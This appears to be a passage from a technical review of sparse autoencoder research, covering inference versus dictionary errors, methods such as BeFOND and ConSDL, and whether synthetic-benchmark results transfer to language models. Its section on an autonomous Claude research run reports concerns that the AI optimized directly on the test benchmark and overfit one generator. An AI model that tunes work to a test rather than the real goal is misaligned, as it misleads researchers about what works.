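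Even with those directions, the strengths come out wrong. In the earlier example with three directions around a circle, the true strengths were 2, 1 and 0. A tied encoder projects the activation vector onto each direction and applies a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. This gives 1.5, 0 and 0. If only one feature is active at a time, recovery is exact because the other projections are zero or negative and the ReLU removes them. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery requires extremely sparse features.

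"Extremely sparse" here means that two features are almost never active together. SynthSAEBench-16k is far from this. Its average feature fires on only 0.2% of samples, but there are so many features that 34 are active at once.

The theorem also needs an unstated condition. It allows any number of spare latents, but in the circle example a single spare latent makes it false. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative directions of the two axes reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly, whatever the planted features are. The planted directions leave an error whenever two features fire together, so they are not optimal.

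The assumption about cosines is restrictive too. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all have cosines of zero or less with one another, so the theory covers no more than two features per dimension, compared with 21 in SynthSAEBench-16k. The theory also concerns strengths more than directions. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the planted directions with about 20 features active at once, so finding directions does not require extreme sparsity.

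As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the entries of the activation vector differently in the reconstruction error. Entries that mix many features should count less, because interference affects them most. Nobody knows which entries those are in a real model, so the method treats high variance as a sign of less mixing and gives high-variance entries more weight. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this brought the recovered strengths closer to the true ones when features were active often. It would probably do little on SynthSAEBench-16k, where random directions spread every feature over all 768 entries and the variances are roughly equal.

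On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the automated interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The latents therefore became easier to describe, but this doesn't show that shrinking or vanishing occurs in Pythia or that the new latents are closer to the model's true features.

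## Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder performs inference, which means working out which features are active in an activation vector and how strongly. The decoder learns a dictionary of the features' directions. Either can fail alone. Latents with good directions can fire at the wrong times, and no encoder can find the right strengths for directions missing from the dictionary.

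With synthetic data, researchers can test the encoder and the dictionary separately. They can give an inference method the planted directions and check the strengths it returns. They can also keep an autoencoder's learned dictionary, replace only the encoder, and see whether recovery improves.

### One pass or many

A standard encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation vector, followed by a threshold. This is amortised inference: training finds the weights once, and every later sample reuses them. Older sparse coding methods solve a new problem for every sample. They hold the dictionary D fixed and search for the non-negative strengths f that minimise

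½‖a − Df‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using one pass instead of this search. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such a gap exists. Choi and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that optimising the strengths directly, with the dictionary fixed, substantially improves recovery.

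The example with three directions around a circle shows where the gap comes from. For an activation vector (x, y), the strength of feature 1 is x + 0.58y when features 1 and 2 are active, and x − 0.58y when features 1 and 3 are active. No single weighted sum of x and y can equal both, even with a threshold applied afterwards.

An iterative method can get both cases right. It starts with all strengths at zero. In each round it projects the part of a that is still unexplained onto every direction, adds a fraction of the results to the strengths, and sets negative strengths to zero. For the vector (1.5, 0.87), with a fraction of two thirds and no sparsity penalty, the strengths after the first three rounds are (1, 0, 0), (1.33, 0.33, 0) and (1.56, 0.56, 0). After ten rounds they are (1.97, 0.97, 0), close to the correct answer of (2, 1, 0). FISTA, a standard solver that several of these experiments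 use, is a faster version of this procedure.

### Explaining away

In that example, feature 2 became visible only after the method subtracted part of feature 1. Conversely, a feature can look active until another one accounts for the same evidence, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses a wet lawn as an example. Rain wets the lawn and the roof, so its direction in (lawn, roof) coordinates is (2, 3). A sprinkler wets only the lawn, so its direction is (2, 0). Each is active 10% of the time, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.05.

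Suppose the lawn reading is 2. A roof reading of 1.5, halfway between dry and wet, leaves rain and the sprinkler equally likely, at 29% each. A roof reading of 3 raises the probability of rain to 96% and lowers the sprinkler's to 3%. The sprinkler doesn't wet the roof, so the roof reading affects the sprinkler's probability only through the probability of rain.

The paper's own method, BeFOND, has no separate encoder. Each latent i has a probability rᵢ of being on, which the method updates repeatedly. In the simplest version, with noise variance σ², the log-odds of latent i settle at

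prior log-odds + (dᵢ · a − ½‖dᵢ‖²)/σ² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ/σ²

The last term produces explaining away, because latents that are already on reduce the evidence for latents that overlap with them. Without this term, the sprinkler's probability would be 41% whether the roof is wet or dry. When the roof is wet, rain starts at 98%, which lowers the sprinkler's log-odds by about 3.5 and its probability to 2%.

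| | Rain (roof 1.5) | Sprinkler (roof 1.5) | Rain (roof 3) | Sprinkler (roof 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| BeFOND | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best encoder with one weighted sum per latent | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The one-pass encoder does some explaining away, since its sprinkler latent has a negative weight on the roof reading. But this weight is the same for every input, and the encoder underestimates the sprinkler's probability when the roof is neutral. Averaged over all inputs, the encoder's divergence from the exact probabilities is about 2.5 times BeFOND's.

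The same paper proves a general version for features that are either on or off, observed with noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no function of one weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is on for every input, because the correct weights depend on how uncertain the other features are, which changes from input to input. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka when they use a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the other latents.

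However, the proposition doesn't give the size of the error, which can be small on SynthSAEBench-16k. The supervised probes described earlier also use one weighted sum and a threshold, and they reached a mean F1 of 0.974. An encoder could in principle use the same weights. BatchTopK's lower F1 on that benchmark, 0.73 to 0.82, must therefore be due mostly to the solution reached in training rather than to the limits of a one-pass encoder.

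### Does more flexible inference help?

Matching Pursuit autoencoders subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, which is a kind of explaining away. If the encoder were the main problem, they should have an advantage when features overlap heavily.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench between 256 and 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. They trained every architecture at an L0 of 25 and adjusted the amount of training data to the autoencoder's size. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features, and suggest that this may be why simple encoders are hard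 to beat.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. The closest of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.10 in 1,536. One pick from a random dictionary would remove about 6% of the remaining squared length in 256 dimensions and about 1% in 1,536. Matching Pursuit makes 25 picks on every sample, no matter how few of the sample's features are active, and in 256 dimensions even a wrong pick noticeably improves the reconstruction.

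Matching Pursuit also has trouble correcting its mistakes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that if two active features have directions with a positive cosine, the activation of the first latent picked includes part of the second feature's strength. With strengths of 2 and 1 and a cosine of 0.5, the first latent gets an activation of 2.5 and the second gets 0.75. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's version can pick a latent again, but a pick with a positive projection only adds to that latent's activation, so it can't lower the 2.5. Other latents then fire to fit the remaining error.

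These problems affect which latents fire more than they affect the directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* repeated the sweep on a slightly simpler version of the data, in which a child's strength doesn't depend on its parent's, and gives the MCC at each size:

| Architecture | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
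| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Matching Pursuit's MCC falls very little as overlap increases, and at 256 dimensions it is well ahead of the other three. Random directions would get roughly 0.27 in the last column, so part of every score there is due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that flexible inference can produce false detections, but weak evidence that it leads to a worse dictionary.

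### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the encoder more directly. Their data have between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, usually with ten active at once and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training several kinds of autoencoder, they compared three ways of getting strengths from the same learned dictionary: the autoencoder's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. They scored each method by the correlation between recovered and true strengths.

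All three methods scored about 0.15 to 0.4. FISTA with the planted directions scored at least 0.95 at every size, so the strengths were recoverable and the learned directions kept the scores low. This result doesn't depend much on FISTA's sparsity penalty. With the best penalty at 5,000 features, replacing the encoder raised the score of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 or more that FISTA reached with the planted directions.

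DL-FISTA, a classical method, learns its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. On 100 features, it scored 0.98 with only 1,000 training samples. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU got worse with more data. But DL-FISTA's score dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, so per-sample inference didn't solve dictionary learning at that size either.

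There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training samples. With 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature fires only about ten times in training, compared with 100,000 times for a feature at the lowest firing rate in SynthSAEBench-16k, so it isn't surprising that no method found the directions. Second, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders were barely sparse on the smaller datasets, where about 90% of their latents fired on a typical sample, and without sparsity nothing in the loss favours the planted directions.

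With TopK, which enforces sparsity, the encoder was by contrast the weaker part. On 100 features, the dictionary's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the planted ones, and FISTA with this dictionary scored 0.87. Only about half of the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were correct.

In one experiment, the encoder alone was at fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder on three features in two dimensions, leaving out one of the three possible pairs. With an extra layer, the encoder recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly for the pairs in the training data, but it was completely wrong on the missing pair, treating those samples as if they came from the familiar pairs. A method that solves for each sample's features from scratch doesn't depend on which combinations were common in training. The encoder's failure could matter to anyone using latents to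 monitor a model in unusual situations.

### When a better encoder helps

Choi and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on larger datasets, with 768 dimensions, about 60 features active per sample and a million training samples. They used FISTA to recompute the strengths for trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders:

| Autoencoder | Planted features | Average cosine of directions | Strength correlation, own encoder | Strength correlation, FISTA |
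|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The table shows that differences in dictionary quality explain most of the conflicting evidence. When a dictionary's directions are nearly right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error, and replacing it removes most of that error. Replacing the encoder barely helps when the directions are poor. The findings of O'Neill and colleagues and of Barin-Pacela and colleagues can therefore both be true, for dictionaries of different quality.

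But swapping the encoder after training can't show why a dictionary is poor. During training, the decoder's updates depend on the encoder's output. If a latent fires at the wrong times, each update pulls its direction towards whatever was present at those times. A bad encoder could therefore produce a bad dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards wouldn't fix it. To test this, researchers have to change the inference method during training.

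### ConSDL

Choi and colleagues did this with a method called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each batch of samples, it carries out four steps:

1. FISTA finds the strengths for each sample, using the current dictionary.
2. A second calculation adjusts the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty. This undoes the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and it can't activate new latents.
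3. The method finds pairs of latents that fired on the same sample and point in very similar directions. It adds a penalty to the loss if their cosine is above a chosen limit.
4. It updates the dictionary while holding the strengths fixed.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on 16 datasets, combining four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 12,288 features with four levels of imbalance in firing rates. ConSDL recovered the features' directions and strengths almost perfectly on all 16, including those where the standard autoencoders failed. This is much better than DL-FISTA's result at a similar number of features, though Choi and colleagues also had far more training data.

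Better inference alone doesn't explain ConSDL's success, because its second and third steps also matter. When Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M using only FISTA, about 9,800 latents died. Adding the second step prevented this but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the third step removed.

### BeFOND and rare features

BeFOND changes both inference and the way the dictionary learns. With ordinary gradient descent, rare features get a weaker training signal. Based on the target firing rates in SynthSAEBench-16k, the rarest feature would need 800 times as many steps as the most common one for the same relative improvement. Most autoencoders use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each update. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that, in a simplified setting, the ratio with Adam is still at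 least the square root of the original ratio, or about 28 here.

BeFOND instead uses the natural gradient, which scales each update according to how much a parameter affects the model's predictions overall. A rare feature's direction affects few predictions, so its updates become larger. According to the paper's theorem, every direction then improves at the same rate, however often its feature fires. This holds for a single batch with the inferred firings fixed, and only if the model's expected firing statistics match those in the batch. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inferred firings are right, and if they are wrong, the dictionary reaches the wrong directions sooner.

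The main test used SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, again without scaling children's strengths. F1 here is averaged over features after one-to-one matching, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier F1 scores. Each "retuned" row is a single run with a different L0, a learning rate that falls towards the end, and extra measures to keep latents alive. The other rows are averages of three runs.

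| Method | MCC | F1 | F1, rarest quarter of features | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 45 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 35 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 20 | 5,159 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 35 | 149 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 30 | 2 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 54 | 570 |
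| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 45 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 35 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 40 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 36 | 0.3 |

BeFOND has the highest MCC and F1, both overall and for rare features. It beats the standard recipes by a wide margin, but retuning JumpReLU closes about nine tenths of the MCC gap while keeping a one-pass encoder. Much of the original gap came from dead latents, which made up about half of the standard JumpReLU autoencoder's latents. Retuning helped less with detection, where the best retuned F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.97 for BeFOND.

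Matching Pursuit also does much better here than with 4,096 latents, and beats all the standard recipes. When every feature has a latent available, less residual is left for it to fit with the wrong latents. Its reputation for learning poor features may therefore be largely due to the narrow dictionary.

### Taking BeFOND apart

The method that combines iterative inference with Adam explains away, as BeFOND does, but its MCC is lower than that of all three retuned one-pass autoencoders. Better inference during training is evidently not enough to get the best directions.

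An ablation of the learning rule supports the same conclusion. The researchers combined natural or ordinary gradients for inference with natural or ordinary gradients for learning. With natural gradients for both, the autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Neither version with ordinary gradients for learning reached that score in 100,000 updates, even though one used natural gradients for inference. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the learning rule wasn't the only difference, and plain gradient descent is a weaker baseline than Adam. Even so, a hundredfold difference in speed is hard to explain by tuning.

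Another ablation shows that inference matters too. In 256 dimensions with 4,096 latents, removing the term that lets active latents suppress overlapping ones lowered BeFOND's MCC from 0.69 to 0.28, about what random directions would score. Keeping only the interactions that make latents excite each other turned on almost all the latents and also gave an MCC of 0.28. This is the clearest evidence that poor inference during training can ruin a dictionary. A standard encoder need not do as badly as BeFOND without suppression, because it learns its own weights and can partly compensate. JumpReLU reached 0.56 in the same number of dimensions.

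BeFOND brings improvements, but its current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same amount of data.

### Which explanation fits the experiments?

The dictionary is the more immediate problem in most of the large failures. When its directions are far from the planted ones, no replacement encoder tested so far has fixed the result. The directions are this far off mainly when there are many features, features are rare, or training data are scarce. The encoder becomes the main source of error once the directions have cosines of about 0.97 or more with the planted ones, and it is also the main source for combinations of features that were absent from training.

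The cause of a poor dictionary seems to depend on how much the features overlap. At the standard 768 dimensions, one-pass autoencoders can learn good directions if enough latents stay alive and rare features get enough training. At 256 dimensions, where features overlap more, JumpReLU lost about 1,200 of its 4,096 latents and its MCC fell sharply, while Matching Pursuit's barely changed. Better inference probably matters more there. But overlap can't be the only cause, because the one-pass TopK autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained in only 100 dimensions found 99.9% of the directions.

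Some errors would remain even with perfect inference, because mixed directions give a lower reconstruction loss when there are too few latents. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, BeFOND's MCC was 0.81, and the informal estimate of the ceiling is about 0.87. A better encoder or a faster learning rule could therefore close at most part of the gap to 1.

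## Do results on synthetic data carry over to language models?

Researchers test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data because they want to use them on real language models, so the scores matter only as evidence of how well the autoencoders will work on those models.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. If a method can't find the directions in data built to satisfy its assumptions, we shouldn't expect it to find them in a language model, where those assumptions hold at best approximately.

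This argument justifies warning against methods that do badly on synthetic data, but it doesn't show that methods that do well there will also do well on a language model, which may contain obstacles that the generator lacks. For example, TopK recovered nearly all the planted features in the easier dataset of Korznikov and colleagues, but on a real model its trained autoencoders scored little better than partly random ones. The ranking of methods may also change, because a method that does worse than another on synthetic data could do better on a language model if it depends less on the assumptions.

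The argument also applies only to methods that share the generator's assumptions. An autoencoder designed for features with a different structure could do badly on SynthSAEBench and still work well on a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that autoencoders are limited by their architectures and training, because they struggle even on data where the linear representation hypothesis holds. They reject the common explanation that autoencoders fail on language models because the hypothesis may not hold exactly. Their conclusion seems too strong. Their results show that current architectures would fail even if the hypothesis were true, but it could also be false, and then a better architecture of the same kind would still fail.

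### Is the synthetic data harder than the real thing?

Failure on synthetic data is weaker evidence of failure on language models if the synthetic data are harder than real activations. SynthSAEBench-16k may be harder, because its planted directions overlap more than would be expected in a modern model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random features would have an overlap ρ below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark.

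However, interference also depends on how many features are active at once. For SynthSAEBench-16k, the same rough formula gives interference on an inactive feature of √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 times the typical strength. Gemma-2-2B would reach that level with about 100 active features, and a model with 6,000 dimensions with about 270. Nobody knows how many features are really active in these models, but the decoder-cosine test in *Sparse but Wrong* suggested an L0 of around 200 for Gemma-2-2B, which would give 0.29 and make Gemma the harder case.

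These figures assume random directions and equal strengths, and a trained network may do better than random. It could place features at right angles if they often fire together and let them overlap if they never do. The benchmark's directions are random regardless of which features fire together.

So we can't say whether the benchmark is harder or easier overall than a language model. A failure on the benchmark is most informative when researchers can identify the cause and then look for it in a language model.

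### Five patterns that match

As positive evidence for transfer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models and that also appear on their benchmark:

- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench even though they reconstruct poorly.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct very well but do badly on SAEBench.
- Latents are worse detectors than supervised probes.
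- Raising L0 improves recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The benchmark thus behaves like a language model in five respects, but several of these would probably appear on almost any data. A detector that fires more often will find more true positives and produce more false ones. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are similar methods, so they should give similar results. A probe trained with labels should beat a latent trained without them, and a method that chooses its latents one by one for each sample should reconstruct well. These reasons don't explain Matryoshka's success or the poor quality of Matching Pursuit's latents.

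The bigger problem is that all five patterns were known in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put trees into the generator because earlier work had shown that autoencoders struggle with hierarchy, and Matryoshka autoencoders were designed for hierarchy. A generator with this many free settings could be set up in many ways that match the five known patterns, and those setups might give different results on anything new. The match also depends on the training recipe, since Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark.

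Predictions made before anyone has looked at the language model are a much better test, and the benchmark offers some. For example, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose as features overlapped more, so its lead in reconstruction should be larger on narrow language models than on wide ones, other things being equal. The Pythia models would be a reasonable place to check this because they come in several widths and share their training data.

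Results from smaller synthetic experiments have carried over better, because these experiments isolated one cause that researchers could then measure in real models. For example, the formula for dead latents predicted initial death rates well in many real models, and the toy model of absorption explained a failure that researchers also demonstrated in Gemma-2-2B.

### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

The best evidence that a gain on SynthSAEBench can carry over to language models comes from BeFOND, which infers features iteratively and learns rare ones faster. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also reports experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BeFOND and the methods compared with it were trained on the same 50 million tokens, with activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction.

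The two most important tests here are single-feature probing and RAVEL. In single-feature probing, a classifier may use only one latent to detect a labelled concept, and the score is its average accuracy over 113 tasks. In RAVEL, researchers edit the latents to change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and check that this attribute changes while others, such as the city's language, stay the same. The score is the average of the two success rates.

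| Method | MCC, synthetic | F1, synthetic | Single-feature probing, Gemma | RAVEL, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 (retuned 0.81) | 0.45 (retuned 0.68) | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 (retuned 0.84) | 0.55 (retuned 0.83) | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.789 | 0.827 |

The synthetic scores are for 16,384 latents and the Gemma scores for 524,288. BeFOND ranks first in every column, and its lead on RAVEL is far larger than the variation between training runs. Its lead also grows with width. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, its single-feature accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

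The rest of the ranking carried over less well. Iterative inference with Adam had the second-best F1 on synthetic data, slightly ahead of retuned Matryoshka, but it came last of the four on Gemma at every width. That result is more consistent with its MCC on synthetic data, which was lower than that of the retuned autoencoders. Matryoshka and BatchTopK were practically tied on Gemma.

BeFOND's most striking advantage on synthetic data was in detecting features, but on Gemma its clear advantage is in interventions, which SynthSAEBench does not test. Its detection advantage on Gemma is only 1.5 percentage points when the classifier uses one latent, and it nearly vanishes when the classifier may use five (0.817, compared with 0.814 for BatchTopK). When the autoencoder has 16,384 latents, BeFOND is behind BatchTopK on another measure of single-feature detection, how well the latent ranks positive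 examples above negative ones.

The paper also compares BeFOND with Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders from Google. At 524,288 latents, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-feature accuracy of 0.7735 after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. BeFOND alone accounts for little of that thousandfold reduction, because BatchTopK also matched this accuracy with only 50 million tokens. The new autoencoders' rescaled activations and higher L0 may explain much of the reduction.

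This result covers one method on one layer of one model. BeFOND's algorithm carried over, but the researchers chose some of its settings separately for Gemma. Still, someone who had picked BeFOND because of its synthetic scores would have made a good choice.

### Claude's two days on the benchmark

A second case went less well. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had access to SynthSAEBench-16k and instructions to improve the autoencoders. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Overnight it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional hints, F1 reached 0.97, about the same as the supervised probes, and MCC had risen from 0.78 to 0.84.

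The final autoencoder was a Matryoshka with five changes:

- Training starts with a higher L0 and lowers it gradually to the target.
- The first groups of latents learn from their own reconstruction and the full one, but no longer from the ones in between.
- The encoder corrects its first answer once.
- Samples with a large error get slightly more weight in the loss.
- The program sorts latents by how often they fire before dividing them into groups, so a common feature doesn't have to move to an earlier latent.

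The first change was an unused option Claude found in the author's code. The second was also in the code, and the author had hinted at it. The last was the author's idea. Claude contributed the new encoder and the reweighted loss, adapting both from papers it found online, although the reweighting helped very little.

The encoder comes from a 2010 method called LISTA. It encodes the activation vector as usual, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the vector, encodes the remainder, and adds 0.3 times the result to the first encoding. In the example with three directions around a circle, the true strengths were 2, 1 and 0, and a simple projection gave 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the latent for feature 2 stayed off. Subtracting 1.5·d₁ leaves (0, 0.87), whose projection on d₂ is 0.75. The correction adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to latent 2, so it now fires.

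On language models, the encoder with the weight of 0.3 "seems to break". With smaller weights, the author couldn't distinguish any benefit from the noise in SAEBench. The post gives no cause for the failure. This change helped on synthetic data but did not carry over to language models, at least not with the same settings. The other four changes remain mostly unverified, although the author thinks sorting the latents is almost certainly an improvement.

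Signs of trouble also appeared on the synthetic data. With more than three corrections, or with a learned weight in place of 0.3, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs better, but its latents tracked the planted features less well. On a language model, researchers can't check the latents against the true features, so they could have mistaken either change for an improvement.

A different set of Claude agents, working on the same task two weeks earlier, got the F1 of 0.989 reported in the comments with the method that switches off unhelpful latents. That method hadn't been tested on SAEBench either. It should be easy to try, because it changes only how a trained autoencoder is used.

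Another commenter objected that Claude had optimized directly on the test. An AI can try far more ideas than a person, so some will score well by luck. The commenter had seen this in earlier automated probe research, where a large early gain turned out to come from randomness. They recommended keeping a separate test set for the final results.

Luck can't explain most of Claude's gain, because scores on SynthSAEBench-16k barely vary between training runs, though it might explain the tiny gain from the reweighted loss. Nor could the autoencoder have memorized a fixed set of samples, because the generator produces new ones every time. The more serious worry is that Claude fitted the autoencoder to one particular generator, with its 128 trees, four children per parent and firing rates, and the author suspects that this happened.

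The proposed remedy is a suite of generators with different correlations, firing rates and other properties, so that researchers could tune an autoencoder on some of them and test it on the rest. One commenter suggested having a second Claude search for settings on which the new method fails. Testing on such a suite would reveal whether a method depends on having 128 trees, but it would reveal dependence on the linear representation hypothesis only if some of the generators violated that hypothesis.

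### Features that are not single directions

Language models seem to represent some things using more than a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calculations such as "two days after Monday". The circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction in it stands for "day of the week".

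An autoencoder can still reconstruct such a circle. If it has seven latents, one pointing at each day, it can represent each day with a single active latent. These latents are easy to describe, but a list of them doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. If it has three latents spaced evenly around the circle, it represents most days as a mixture of two, and none of the latents has to correspond to a day. MCC couldn't score either solution because the circle has no single planted direction to compare a latent with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their generator, but they note that evaluating autoencoders on such data is difficult.

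Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) described the problem more generally in *Projecting Assumptions*. They showed that choosing an encoder means making an assumption about the shape of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and need similar numbers of dimensions. The autoencoders failed to recover concepts that broke these assumptions, both in toy data and in real activations. The researchers also designed an autoencoder that measures distances instead of projections, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed.

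If they are right, which autoencoder is best depends on how the concepts are arranged. A ranking from SynthSAEBench would then apply to a language model only to the extent that the model's concepts are arranged like the generator's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose using synthetic data to compare rival hypotheses about representation, by building a generator on each hypothesis, training autoencoders on each generator's data, and seeing which training runs most resemble those on language models.

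In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that curves don't count against the linear picture, because ordinary linear features can produce them. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction, all seven directions are perpendicular, and the feature for a day also fires weakly on the days next to it. As the input moves through the week, the activation vector traces a closed loop, although every feature is a single direction. Peng and colleagues found small sets of latents that reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. So whether a model has one circular feature or seven overlapping linear ones may depend partly on which description is more convenient.

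### Do language models use superposition?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned the other half of the premise, that networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The argument is mostly about neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons, called the MLP, which reads from the residual stream, the activation vector passed from layer to layer, and adds its output back to it. The evidence for superposition came largely from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

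Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. Many neurons that look mixed started with one job and expanded into related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

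Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, though, since even a vague description would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the descriptions were used to predict a neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

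*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix two topics, but it adds "John" in both cases. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

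This is a serious problem for the synthetic benchmarks when autoencoders are trained on MLP neurons. If the neurons are already close to the true features, a generator with 21 overlapping features per dimension is the wrong model. But many autoencoders, including BeFOND and its competitors on Gemma, are trained on the residual stream, where superposition seems hard to avoid. Pythia-160M has 36,864 neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented a single feature, there would be 48 vectors for each dimension. If the vectors were random, their overlap ρ would be about 0.17, close to the benchmark's 0.15. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons.

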